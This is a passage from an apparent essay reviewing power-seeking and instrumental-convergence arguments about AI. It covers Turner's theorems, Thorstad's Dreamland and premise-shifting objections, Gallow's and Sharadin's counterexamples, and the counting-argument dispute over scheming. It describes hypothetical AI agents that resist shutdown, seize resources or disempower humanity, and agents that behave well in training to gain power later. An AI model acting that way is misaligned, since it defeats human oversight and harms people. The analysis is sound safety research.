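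None of this explains why having more choices should help a player win. Levene and Fenner treat that as a separate assumption about chess, and cite Hartmann, who found a strong correlation between how many choices players had and how often they won. They also show that looking further ahead doesn't always help.

The chess result seems to support the idea that random goals favour restricting other people, which the other theorems don't prove. But the program assumes that its opponent's interests are completely opposed to its own, which limits the result in the same way as Stavrianos's proof about scarce power.

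### Ngo and Turner on universe histories

Before he proved these results, Turner discussed the question with fellow AI safety researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo had heard people argue that "most" utility functions lead to convergent means, and thought this depended heavily on how one counts them. He considered an agent that takes many of its actions at random. Only an extremely complex utility function could fit all of those actions, and it would have to become more complex the longer the agent ran. So even a very simple agent can correspond to an enormously complex utility function, and the set of all utility functions includes a great many that describe nothing we would recognise as pursuing a goal.

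Turner shared the intuition that a uniform draw from utility functions over universe histories might not produce convergence, but maintained that most reward functions do. He gave three reasons for the difference. Reward usually adds up over time, so an agent that finds a way to get it can get more by using the same method again, and has reason to protect itself. Reward also depends on observations, whereas a utility function can depend on every detail of the universe. Finally, the observations are the agent's own, which makes its position in the world especially important. He added that simple utility functions might mostly favour seeking power even if the full set does not.

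Turner's later results show that convergence doesn't require rewards that add up over time. A goal about the whole sequence of pictures in the corridor need not have such rewards, yet it produces a stronger bias than a goal about the last picture. The feature that seems to matter most is whether the goal can depend on key presses that make no difference to what the robot sees, since allowing this removed the bias. A goal based on observations can't depend on those presses unless the observations record them.

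Another participant objected that randomness needn't require a complicated utility function. If the history includes a note on how the agent generated each action, a utility function can count the notes marked "random". Ngo replied that we would need a different kind of note for every possible way of making decisions. He thought it would then be better to stop talking about utility functions and study the decision procedures directly.

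### Can an agent's goal be about its own actions?

One response to the last row of the table is that goals about action histories aren't goals in any useful sense. A typical utility function of this kind might assign 0.9 to one history and 0.1 to another that differs only in whether the robot pressed a dead key. It is hard to say what an agent with these preferences wants, and we could reasonably decide that the convergence thesis was never meant to cover such agents.

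Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose arguments Shah had been discussing, gave a more practical reply. If we train an AI system by grading later outcomes, he argued, training will penalise behaviour that wastes effort going round in circles, and so remove any preference for histories full of circles. Another commenter answered that we first need a reason to think that an agent cares about outcomes, and only then can we infer that it will pursue convergent means. Yudkowsky's point about training could well provide that reason, but it is a claim about how people build AI, and no theorem about coherence implies it.

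Excluding actions altogether would exclude too much, because ordinary rules of conduct are about actions. Someone who refuses to lie may reject one history in favour of another that ends the same way, because the first requires them to lie. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank is partly of this kind, since fairness and the rule of law concern how he gets the money. In the exchange between Ngo and Turner, one participant described a robot whose utility is zero minus the badness of the sins it commits. That utility function takes one line to write down, but it would be very hard to describe the same robot by listing the outcomes it prefers.

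A rule of conduct is still very unusual among utility functions over action histories. "Never lie" assigns the same value to vast numbers of histories, whereas independent sampling gives each history an unrelated value. We can therefore infer little about agents that follow rules from the even split between shutting down and continuing.

Whether such agents would resist shutdown depends on how their goals count compliance. Suppose a robot has three promises to keep and a 10% chance of breaking each one. If it gains a point for every promise it keeps, staying on is worth 2.7 points on average and shutting down is worth nothing, so it stays on. If it instead loses a point for every promise it breaks, staying on is worth −0.3 points on average, so it shuts down. Shah made a similar distinction about the twitching robot. A superintelligent agent that wanted to twitch as much as possible would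 be a threat, since it might gather resources to keep itself running, but a robot whose motors follow a random number generator would do nothing to prevent a breakdown.

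## Whether a uniform distribution is the right picture of ignorance

In the corridor example, the chance that shutdown was best rose from 1/9 to 1/2 when we let goals depend on key presses that have no effect. For both figures, we drew every history's value independently from the same distribution. People usually defend this choice as neutral, and so suitable for someone who knows nothing about the agent's goal. That defence draws on two older ideas about how to represent ignorance.

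### Indifference and maximum entropy

According to the principle of indifference, we should give possibilities the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. If a parcel is in one of 50 lockers and we know nothing else, each locker gets 1/50. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) gives a more exact version. If swapping some names throughout our evidence leaves the evidence unchanged, then swapping those names in a hypothesis shouldn't change its probability. This condition is natural, but modern probability theory doesn't require it, so someone could give locker 7 a probability of 90% without breaking any of the theory's rules.

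Tarsney's symmetry condition is the same principle applied to final outcomes. The principle works only if our evidence is symmetrical. If we know that engineers built a robot to serve coffee, we have a reason to treat "coffee on the desk" and "no coffee" differently.

In 1957 the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed a more general rule, the principle of maximum entropy. The entropy of a distribution is −Σ *p* log *p*, which is higher when the probabilities are more even. Jaynes held that we should choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what we know, because any other would add information we don't have. For an ordinary die this gives 1/6 for each face, just as indifference does. In his best-known example, we also know that the die's rolls average 4.5 instead of 3.5. The probabilities then rise from about 5% for a one to about 35% for a six, with each face about 1.45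 times as likely as the one below it.

For a continuous quantity such as a utility, which distribution has the highest entropy depends on what we hold fixed. If we know only that a utility lies between 0 and 1, it is the uniform distribution, and Turner and colleagues use the term "maximum-entropy" for independent draws of this kind. If the utility can be any number and we fix its average and standard deviation, it is the normal distribution, which Gallow used. If the utility must be positive and we fix only its average, it is the exponential distribution, in which low values are common and high values are rare. All three therefore have some claim to represent ignorance.

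The classic objection to both principles is that the answer also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we spread our belief evenly over the possible values of a number between 0 and 1, the number has a 50% chance of being above 1/2. If we spread it evenly over the possible values of the number's square instead, the chance is 75%.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), an online essay, illustrates this with a puzzle named after the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. We draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a chord of the circle at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? If we choose the chord's two ends at random on the circle, the probability is 1/3. If we choose a random point along a random radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, it is 1/2. If we choose the chord's midpoint at random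 from the area inside the circle, it is 1/4. The essay concludes that "random" has no definite meaning here until we specify how to pick the chord.

Jaynes disagreed. He argued in 1973 that since the circle's size and position are unspecified, the answer shouldn't change if we enlarge or move the circle, and only 1/2 passes this test. Relabelling states is a similar test for goals, and it does settle the chance of shutdown at the fork. But we need a list of states before we can relabel them, and we can't work out how long that list should be from our ignorance of the goal.

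### What changes with the shape of the distribution

At the fork, a very patient robot only has to rank four final states, each of which it can reach with certainty. Shutdown therefore has a 25% chance of ranking first if the four utilities are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, whether or not it is uniform. When the options are lotteries, the robot's choice also depends on how far apart the utilities are, so the shape of the distribution can matter.

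The table shows this with two choices from earlier sections. The first is Tarsney's choice between the veto and the boost. The second is a choice among three of Gallow's acts, one whose outcome is certain and two that could each lead to any of four equally likely worlds.

| How the values are spread | "Off" is best at the fork | The veto beats the boost | The certain act is the best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
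| Evenly (uniform) | 25% | 67% | 42% |
| Mostly low, a few high (exponential) | 25% | 50% | 31% |
| Mostly high, a few low (the exponential reversed) | 25% | 80% | 49% |

More lopsided distributions can push the veto's share as close as we like to 0% or 100%. So the difficulty Tarsney found in ranking kinds of power remains even if we require independent draws.

The last column bears on Gallow's conclusion that random desires favour acts that leave less to chance. Under the exponential distribution this bias reverses. Each of the two uncertain acts is best about 34% of the time, and the certain act only 31%. The certain act's value is a single draw, which is usually low, while an uncertain act's value is an average of four draws, which are more likely to include one of the rare high values. His result that any two acts are equally likely to be the better one also fails, because the certain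 act beats a single uncertain one only 41% of the time.

None of this contradicts Gallow's proofs, which assume a symmetric distribution. The exponential distribution isn't an obvious answer to his challenge to name a better one, but it is hard to say why it would be a worse picture of ignorance. His other two biases are more robust, because in the simple examples he used for them, every plan leads to one prize or world for certain, so the probabilities don't depend on the distribution's shape.

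The result for the fork doesn't require the values of the resting places to be independent. A robot that likes one resting place might tend to like all of them, and "off" would still be best a quarter of the time, provided that relabelling the places didn't change the distribution and ties never occurred. The figure changes when the robot regards some places as more alike than others. If it doesn't care which room it ends up in, the three rooms share one value, and "off" is best half the time.

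Turner and colleagues count permutations of the states so that they don't have to choose the shape of the distribution. But giving every permutation equal weight applies the principle of indifference again, this time to the labels of the states.

### Dreamland

Thorstad uses the problem of dividing up possibilities to object to the power-seeking theorems. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland.

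Suppose Dreamland has nine states and takes the place of "off" at the fork. The robot can now stay in any of twelve states, nine in Dreamland and three in the live part of the building. If we draw all twelve rewards independently, the best state is in Dreamland with probability 3/4. With a single "off" state, the chance of the robot ending up harmless was 1/4. With 297 states in Dreamland, it would be 99%.

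Defenders of the theorems could agree that most agents would enter Dreamland. Thorstad answers that the danger would then be easy to remove, since engineers could teach their systems about Dreamland. Defenders could instead say that a sophisticated agent would value all the ways of counting sheep about equally. If the nine states share one value, there are only four independent values again, and the chance of ending up in Dreamland falls back to 1/4. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but he thinks it abandons the style of argument that the theorems rely on. If nine states can count as one, we can't conclude much from the fact that a model happens to represent shutdown as one state.

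Even if most agents would enter Dreamland, they may not be safe. In Thorstad's model, nothing can disturb an agent once it is there, but a real computer that counts sheep needs electricity, and people can unplug it. A robot that cared strongly about which sheep it was counting would have a reason to stop people from unplugging it.

The best reply is probably to agree that similar states should count as one, and to apply this to the live states too. The result then depends on how many differences the agent cares about on each side. If the nine inert states fall into three kinds, with one value for each kind, Dreamland is best half the time. Random agents tend to avoid shutdown only if live futures differ more, by the agents' own standards, than inert ones do. This is plausible for goals about the outside world, because a running machine can change much more of the world than one that is switched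 off.

But that is an assumption about what agents care about, and it doesn't follow from ignorance. Thorstad, building on Gallow, argues more generally that we can't show that agents are dangerously power-seeking without substantive assumptions like this one.

Counting permutations doesn't provide the assumption either. If a reward function gives the nine inert states one value and the three rooms three other values, there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 ways to assign these values to the twelve states. The inert states still share a value in only six of them. The other 1,314 describe robots that prefer some ways of counting sheep to others. Weighting the whole orbit equally therefore gives nearly all the weight to goals that, according to the reply above, a sophisticated agent wouldn't have.

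### How easily could the goal have been different?

Thorstad's earlier objection would apply even if everyone agreed on the list of states. He argues that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them, and so he calls the permutations "motivationally inert."

One reply is that the count describes how easily an agent could have had a different goal, not the agent's psychology. If most rearrangements of its values lead to resisting shutdown, then the designers of an agent that doesn't resist were lucky, and they shouldn't expect the same luck with every system they build.

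Thorstad regards this as the most natural way to understand Turner and colleagues. He answers that whether a permuted goal could easily have come about depends on how the agent learns its values, which the model leaves out. As in his example of robbing an old lady, many harmful arrangements may be possible even though none could easily have come about. He adds that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down was better than disempowering humanity.

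The usefulness of the count seems to depend on how much of the process is random. Suppose designers succeed 90% of the time in giving a robot a goal that favours shutdown, and each failure produces a random permutation of the intended values. At the original fork, the robot avoids shutdown with probability 0.1 × 3/4, or 7.5%. If the designers succeed half the time, the probability is 37.5%.

The theorems are relevant to the 3/4, but the rate of failure has to be estimated from evidence about training. Even the 3/4 depends on failures being spread evenly over the permutations. Designers might instead make the same mistake repeatedly, and that mistake could favour shutdown or oppose it. Thorstad similarly objects to models that assume nothing about designers. We want to know what will happen given the choices people will make, and such models show at most that people should use some judgement.

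### Weighting goals by simplicity

We could give more weight to goals with short descriptions instead of weighting all goals equally. Arbital did something like this by considering only utility functions that fit into a short program. A common version of this weighting gives a goal that takes *L* bits to write down a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

Dreamland shows how this can change the result. Suppose each value takes ten bits to write down, and each goal needs one more bit to indicate which of two formats it uses. The long format lists a separate value for each of the twelve places and takes 121 bits. The short format lists three values for the rooms and one for the whole of Dreamland, and takes 41 bits.

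Each short goal has 2⁸⁰ times the weight of each long one, but there are 2⁸⁰ times as many long goals, so the two formats have equal total weight. If we ignore ties, the chance that Dreamland is best is therefore the average of 1/4 and 3/4, or 1/2. If we weighted every goal equally, the short ones would make almost no difference and the chance would be about 3/4.

This result depends on the language we write the goals in. If indicating the short format took ten more bits, short goals would have only about a thousandth of the weight of long ones, and the chance would go back up to almost 3/4. Similarly, a goal that treats the nine states alike takes fewer bits to write in a language that has a single word for "Dreamland". Weighting goals by simplicity therefore means we have to choose a language instead of choosing how to divide up the possibilities, although some languages may be easier to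 defend than others.

### The dispute over counting arguments

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) is the best-known attack on this style of reasoning. It criticizes an argument in Carlsmith's report on scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. Carlsmith argued that a very wide range of goals could lead a system to scheme, while a system that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. People make the same inference from "most goals" to "probably" when they use random goals to predict what AI will do.

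Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to a question with a known answer. When a neural network learns from examples, it could find the general rule, or memorise the examples and respond arbitrarily to everything else. There are far more ways to respond arbitrarily, so if we reason by counting, we should expect networks to memorise.

They illustrate this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers, and the network trained on only 992 pairs. Each of the other 99,999,008 pairs could be given any of the possible answers, and the share of all these combinations that gets even half of the unseen problems right is too small for standard software to compute. Yet the network learned to add pairs it hadn't seen. Larger networks can represent even more bad functions, but they usually generalise better than small ones.

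The two then argue against the principle of indifference itself. They say that it works for dice only because people make dice to be fair. If we applied it to the angles at which a die could come to rest, we would expect dice to balance on their corners. If we applied it to just two possibilities, "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event would get a probability of 50%.

Belrose and Pope also consider a restricted principle from the philosopher Michael Huemer, which applies indifference only to whatever is most fundamental in explaining the rest. This could justify counting goals if a system had a separate goal that explained its behaviour. They think a system usually learns many habits of behaviour, and people describe some of those habits as a goal. Belrose later explained that this part of the argument is only a fallback, because anyone who rejects indifference altogether has already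 rejected the counting argument. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Rejecting indifference altogether seems too strong. Nobody designed the 50 lockers to be a fair lottery, but if we know nothing else, it would be odd to be confident that the parcel is in locker 7. Belrose and Pope show that equal weights can be badly wrong, but we can't infer from that which weights to use when we have little evidence.

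The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and others replied that, in the example about memorising, one should count the programs that could produce each function rather than the functions themselves, which are complete tables of questions and answers. A simple rule takes few bits to write down, and the program's remaining bits can be anything, so a great many programs contain the same rule.

In the addition example, a program that stores the 992 training answers needs about 14,000 bits, however it responds to other questions. Suppose a program that can add needs 1,000 bits. A randomly generated program then has about a 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of containing the rule and a 2⁻¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ chance of containing the list, so a random program that fits the examples almost certainly uses a rule. If we count this way, we should expect generalisation, and the comparison with memorising no longer discredits counting arguments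 in general.

A commenter on the essay added that the comparison with scheming is imperfect. A network that memorises gives wrong answers to new questions, so we can detect the failure, but a capable schemer would answer them correctly whatever its goal, to avoid detection. The success of networks on unseen problems is therefore weaker evidence about their goals than about their ability to add.

Another reader asked what counting goals still adds once we weight them by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, nearly every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but a guess of about 60% is very probably close. A third reader replied that one can multiply the number of possibilities by their relative probability, and that for every reasonable weighting they could think of, most goals would still differ from what people want. That may be right, but the conclusion then depends on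 the weighting as well as the number of goals.

The readers of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* had a similar argument, in which one claimed that unless we add very specific information, friendly goals occupy a tiny fraction of almost any space of goals. The essay's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and replied that of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal smarter than a mouse, perhaps only a vanishingly small fraction would give it legs, yet natural selection produces legs easily. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks it is weaker evidence the further our way of counting is from the process that produces the system.

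## Whether human-like goals are the ones that converge

People who argue for convergence usually illustrate it with goals that can be stated in a sentence, such as winning at chess, making paperclips or calculating digits of π. Gallow thinks this makes the thesis look more general than it is. He calls testing it on the few desires that occur to us "an illicit form of anthropomorphism", because it projects human-like desires onto an alien mind.

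Defenders of the thesis make the same accusation against their opponents. Yudkowsky compared the possible minds to a huge map on which all humans fit into one tiny circle, and Bostrom chose counting sand grains as an example of a goal because it is so unlike ours. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin points out that philosophers have long drawn hopeful conclusions from convergence. John Rawls, for instance, argued that people want certain "primary goods" whatever else they want, and based his theory of justice partly on this. Sharadin writes that if Bostrom is right, expecting equally good results from machines shows an "anthropocentric bias".

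The technology researcher Eric Drexler argues more broadly that work on AI safety assumes every capable problem-solving system will resemble an animal. Evolution made animals struggle to survive, but nothing comparable has to shape an AI. He adds that people invented models of rational agents as idealised pictures of humans. If so, choosing a utility function at random removes the human content from the goal, but the agent that maximises it is still modelled on humans.

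Nobody wants to fill the world with paperclips, but the goal is human-like in that we already have a word for paperclips and know what it is to want more of something. The goal in Gallow's counterexample is just as familiar. Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stopping to improve her mind, develop technology or hoard resources would delay the milk. A goal can therefore be easy to name and still give an agent almost no reason to gather resources.

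### What makes a goal reward gathering resources

Suppose an agent controls one machine that makes 1,000 paperclips a day. It can start production at once, or make nothing for 20 days while it acquires nine more machines. Suppose also that Sia can fetch the milk on foot in 30 minutes, or work for a day to buy a van that cuts the trip to 10 minutes.

| Goal | Start at once | Acquire resources first |
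|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible in 100 days | 100,000 | 800,000 |
| As many paperclips as possible in 22 days | 22,000 | 20,000 |
| At least 50,000 paperclips within 100 days | Done on day 50 | Done on day 25 |
| As many paperclips as possible in 100 days, minus 1,000,000 for taking other people's machines | 100,000 | −200,000 |
| Milk as soon as possible | 30 minutes | 24 hours 10 minutes |

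The first goal favours acquiring machines because more paperclips always mean more utility. The agent also loses nothing by waiting, provided it catches up later, and it doesn't care about anything except paperclips. Each of the next three rows changes one of these features. With only 22 days, the extra machines can't make up for the delay. An agent that needs only 50,000 paperclips succeeds with or without the extra machines. An agent that minds taking other people's machines leaves them alone if it minds this more than it values the 700,000 paperclips it would gain.

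Sia's errand is to deliver one quart of milk as quickly as possible. She would take two minutes to unlock a bicycle if it saved her fifteen. But no vehicle can save her more than the 30 minutes the walk takes, so she never has a reason to spend longer than that getting one. Survival is also of limited use to her, because she needs it only until she hands over the milk.

A point of satisfaction weakens the incentive to gather resources but doesn't always remove it. If there is a 2% chance that the single machine will break down and ruin the order for 50,000 paperclips, spare machines would be useful, just as extra resources were useful to Bostrom's agent for checking that it had made exactly 32 paperclips. But spare machines can raise the chance of success by at most two percentage points, so the agent wouldn't try to get them if doing so carried a bigger risk than that. An agent that wants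 as many paperclips as possible would take much bigger risks. Even if a failed attempt to get the machines left it with nothing, it would still try whenever its chance of success was above one in eight, because an eighth of 800,000 is 100,000.

### Goals about microscopic arrangements

Open-ended goals like these are extremely rare if we draw the utility of each outcome independently. Suppose an agent can end up with zero to nine paperclips, and we draw a utility for each number. The chance that every extra paperclip makes the agent better off is 1 in 10!, or about 1 in 3.6 million. A typical draw might rank seven paperclips first, then two, then nine.

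A goal that gives an unrelated value to every microscopic arrangement of the world is even less like wanting more of something. Making a paperclip moves the world from one arrangement to another, which could be better or worse, and having twice as much steel doesn't double the value. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the agent can already choose among 1,000 arrangements, the best of them is worth about 0.999 on average, so more choices can add only about 0.001. The agent also can't ignore side effects, because every footstep moves countless atoms, which changes the value of the result.

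Such an agent could still have a strong reason to want precision. No ordinary action leads to one exact arrangement. If each action could lead to any of 10²⁰ different, equally likely arrangements, the value of every action would be within a billionth of 0.5. An agent that could put every atom where it liked would get almost 1. This would be close to the near-absolute power that Tarsney describes, and nearly any goal of this kind would favour having it. It is less clear that the agent should try to get this power, since the attempt might fail. If its goal covers whole histories, the years it spends trying also have a value, unrelated to that of the final arrangement.

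It is debatable whether we should treat such goals as typical. One reader of Gallow's draft objected to drawing each world's value independently, expecting worlds that share features to have related values.

### Goals that depend on a few features

In 2022 Turner raised a similar objection to his own theorems. They count every way of reassigning rewards among states. In a complicated environment, though, people reward features they can observe, such as dots eaten in Pac-Man, touchdowns in football, or a solved Rubik's cube, instead of choosing a separate number for each state. Shuffling those rewards among the states would nearly always produce a goal that follows no simple rule, which a designer would be unlikely to specify.

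He then asked whether convergence still holds when goals depend only on features. In his first example, an agent that goes left can settle on a triangle or a blank tile. If it goes right, it can settle on a circle, a star or a blank tile. The goal gives each shape a weight, which may be negative, and a blank tile is worth zero. Whatever the three weights are, going right is optimal for at least two thirds of the ways to assign them to the shapes.

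Ties count in favour of going right here, so we compute the strict preferences separately. If we draw the weights independently from one distribution that is symmetric around zero, going right is strictly better with probability 7/12 (58%) and going left with probability 7/24 (29%). In the remaining eighth of cases, the two directions tie because the agent dislikes all three shapes and can find a blank tile on either side.

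Turner's original theorem guaranteed only that at least half of the rearranged goals would favour going right, so features strengthened the guarantee in this case. Features can also weaken it. If a goal depends only on whether the agent is alive or dead, swapping the two weights turns a goal that favours survival into one that favours death, so the goals split evenly between the two. If every state in the same environment had its own reward, the bias towards survival might be 1,000 to 1 or more.

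Turner's general condition is that, for any plausible goal that favours the smaller set of options, the relabelled versions that favour the larger set are also plausible. The counting argument still works when this condition holds. The condition fails in another of his examples, where an agent's reward is a weighted sum of its two coordinates on a grid. Going right leads to positive coordinates, and going left leads to negative ones. An agent with two negative weights goes left even if we swap the weights, so the theorem doesn't apply. If we again draw the weights from a distribution symmetric around zero, exactly half of the agents go left.

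Turner also applied the idea to StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources and fight. Suppose we train a system to maximise a weighted sum of the resources it holds when the game ends. He argues that if any weight is positive, the system will learn to gather as much of that resource as it can. If all the weights are negative, it will learn to throw its resources away, after which it makes no difference whether it loses. If each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, at least one will be positive 75% of the time with two resources and 99.9% of the time with ten.

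A commenter replied that even an agent that wants to end up with nothing might seek power. If it started with a huge stockpile and had an opponent who could interfere, it might cripple the opponent first and build more factories so it could spend faster. Turner answered that he meant the actual game, in which players start with little, and that he had assumed the opponent's strategy was fixed. The answer is fair, but it means the result depends on the environment as well as the features.

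The choice of features matters even more. The StarCraft goals are about holding resources, so most of them unsurprisingly favour gathering resources. If the only feature were how quickly the milk arrived, a positive weight on it would produce Sia's errand. Realistic goals probably assign related values to similar outcomes, but that doesn't make them open-ended.

### Why people who want money don't rob banks

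Thorstad appeals to human goals for the opposite purpose, to argue that agents can find power useful without seizing it. He separates three claims that people often run together:

- Goal Realization: certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
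- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

His refusal to rob a bank shows how the first claim can hold without the third. He pursues some money, since he hopes his employer will pay him every month. Far fewer people pursue wealth in ways that greatly harm others, and hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity. He thinks this is partly because people expect to fail, but also because most find ruling the world unappealing.

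Thorstad (2024) complains that the power-seeking theorems involve "premise shifting", meaning that they prove something other than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Some show that agents will keep their options open or avoid shutdown. Others show that agents have some incentive to seek power, but not that they would go to catastrophic lengths for it. The complaint is right about how people use the theorems, but it doesn't count against the theorems themselves, because Turner and colleagues offered the step from keeping options open to taking resources from others only as a conjecture.

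In the same paper, Thorstad objects to "designer neutrality", the practice of assuming almost nothing about the people who build the system. He accepts that designers may find it hard to choose a good reward function, but says this claim needs an argument. By 2026 he no longer listed designer neutrality as a separate challenge, and relied more on his argument that permutations of an agent's values don't affect what it does.

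The objection seems decisive if we want a forecast, because the designers' choices are among the most important things to know. It matters less if we only want to know what random goals favour, since we then deliberately set those choices aside.

### Useful compared with what?

Arbital's plane ticket example showed that a convergent means has to be better than the best alternative. Sharadin reaches a similar conclusion, that we should say only that one action promotes a goal compared with another. It is natural to say that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires something to compare the action with. If we always compare it with doing nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal. Yet it clearly can, as when a job applicant is certain to get the job unless he sends a follow-up email.

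This means that some claims that sound alarming are harmless. For example, a man called Brett has a reason to cook and eat people rather than poison, because doing so would better serve almost any goal he might have. But we needn't avoid him unless he often has to choose between the two.

Sharadin thinks Bostrom's argument has the same weakness. For almost any goal, acquiring extreme resources is better than acquiring none, but an agent would rarely have only those two options. We could even rule out that choice by giving every agent a basic income. It would be dangerous if agents generally had a reason to prefer extreme resources to moderate ones, but many goals provide no such reason. If you want a stick of gum from the corner store right now, a dollar is as good as a million. If you want to be middle class, great wealth would defeat your purpose.

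The gum example depends on the agent wanting the gum "right now", much as Sia's errand depends on speed. An agent that cared only about getting the gum eventually could use more money to guard against the store closing or the gum selling out. The middle-class example is stronger because the extra wealth itself counts against success.

Bostrom mostly discusses open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of π as possible. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most possible goals are open-ended. If we draw utilities independently, most certainly aren't, as the one in 3.6 million figure for paperclips suggests. Sharadin adds that he would rather not chase a fortune, because the attempt is harder than seeking a moderate amount of money and can fail in worse ways. Gallow makes a similar point with his example of becoming a billionaire.

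How much this helps depends on how quickly extra resources lose their value. Suppose a cautious plan has a 90% chance of bringing in 10 units of resources, a bold plan has a 5% chance of bringing in 1,000, and failure brings nothing. An agent that values every unit equally expects 9 units from the cautious plan and 50 from the bold one, so it chooses the bold plan. If value grows only with the square root of the amount, the cautious plan is worth about 2.8 and the bold one about 1.6, so the agent chooses the cautious plan. People's goals are usually closer to the square-root case, so Sharadin's preference is a poor guide to what an agent that values every unit equally would prefer.

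*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, an online essay, makes a practical proposal that resembles the basic income. It argues that an AI's unintended motives may well take little to satisfy. For example, an AI might want only a high score from whoever grades its work. Developers could give it that score, as long as they hadn't caught it behaving dangerously and the arrangement didn't make it less useful or more ambitious. This could work for a goal that can be fully satisfied, but an agent that always wanted more would still have a reason to take what developers hadn't offered.

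### Where an AI would get its scruples

An agent with a random goal has no particular reason to share the values that keep Thorstad from robbing banks, so somebody would have to give them to an AI. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers this problem for a hypothetical AI that works like a human brain. Such an AI would need good motives towards other people, and the essay says nobody has yet worked out what code would produce them.

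Thorstad answers that existing systems already reproduce many human moral judgements, so we can't assume that a superintelligent one would fail to understand why disempowering humanity is wrong. He recognises that understanding a reason is different from being moved by it, but thinks those who expect an AI to lack moral motivation have to argue for this too.

A system might also acquire human values imperfectly, and some imperfections are much worse than others. Thorstad notes that an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. He describes two more serious possibilities. In "catastrophic underweighting", an agent puts far too little weight on the harm of disempowering people. In "rapid swamping", it values some other goal so much that an achievable amount of success at that goal would outweigh the harm.

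The smaller crime of theft shows how each could arise from a partial copy of human values. Suppose a person gains one point for each unit of resources up to 500, gains nothing for any beyond that, and loses 1,000 points by stealing. This person will never steal. An AI that learns everything correctly except that it loses only 10 points by stealing will steal whenever the stolen resources would add more than 10 points. A second AI learns the full penalty of 1,000 points but not the limit of 500 units, so it will steal whenever it can get more than 1,000 units.

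The errors could also go the other way. An AI that stopped wanting resources at 50 units would be safer than the person it learned from. We can't tell from the arithmetic which error is more likely, but the way people give rewards is some reason to worry about the missing limit. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, note that reward functions often mix people's final goals with their instrumental ones. Someone might reward a system for earning money because money pays for other things. If the system came to value money for its own sake, it would have no reason to stop earning it once those other things were paid for.

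Human values are also numerous, which could make them safer. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that convergence scenarios usually give an agent one overriding goal, whereas AI systems train on texts that express many different human goals and values. It argues that intelligence needs this variety to stay balanced and adaptable in an unpredictable world. An agent with many values has more possible reasons not to seize resources, but it also has more chances to acquire an open-ended goal. If each of 20 values independently had a 10% chance of being open-ended, there would be an 88% chance that at least one was. After satisfying its other values, the agent would still have a use for more resources, unless one of its values counted against taking them.

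Carlsmith takes up these worries in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He agrees that alien motives would be a problem in an AI that optimised extremely hard for long-term outcomes. Even slightly flawed human-like motives could be a problem in such an AI. But he argues that we don't need to build such systems, and he is less worried about AIs with intermediate abilities. The kind of task also matters. On the milk errand, if Sia cared too little about avoiding theft, she might steal a bicycle to get to the store, but she would have no reason to spend more than half an hour stealing anything.

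## Whether training produces anything like a random goal

Developers don't usually give an AI system a goal by writing out its utility function. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the system tries things and a reward function scores the results. An algorithm then adjusts the system's neural network so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. If the trained system pursues a goal of its own, that goal is called its learned objective, and it may differ from the reward function used in training.

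*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) gives an example from the video game CoinRun. An agent was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The rewards in training were correct, but the agent had learned a behavior that only coincided with earning them.

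A result about most reward functions doesn't automatically apply to most learned objectives. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge this in a footnote, where they write that reward changes the network during training but doesn't ensure that the system will aim for reward in new situations.

### Ngo's criticism of optimal policies

In his exchange with Turner about universe histories, Ngo argued that the goals networks learn could be very different from the reward functions used to train them. If networks easily learn to follow rules of conduct but hardly ever learn to plan for consequences, they could do well on almost any reward function without pursuing convergent means.

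He also thought the result would depend on what the system was like when training began. An agent that could already make long-term plans would probably pursue convergent means if it were then trained on a random reward function. A network with random initial settings would more likely get stuck in some mediocre habit and never develop anything we could call a goal. Since developers choose the rewards during training, they might be able to produce intelligent systems that lack whatever large-scale ambition requires.

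Ngo's other objection was that optimal policies are the wrong thing to study. The optimal policy for a human, judged by reproductive success, would probably involve being born with an enormous amount of knowledge, and we can't learn anything from that about how people behave. He compared an optimal policy to a cheat sheet, because it lists the best action for every state without requiring any skill. We can also predict a good deal about a system's behavior without knowing the optimal policy. Ngo knew almost nothing about optimal play in StarCraft, but he was sure that AlphaStar, an AI system that plays the game, wasn't going to take over the world.

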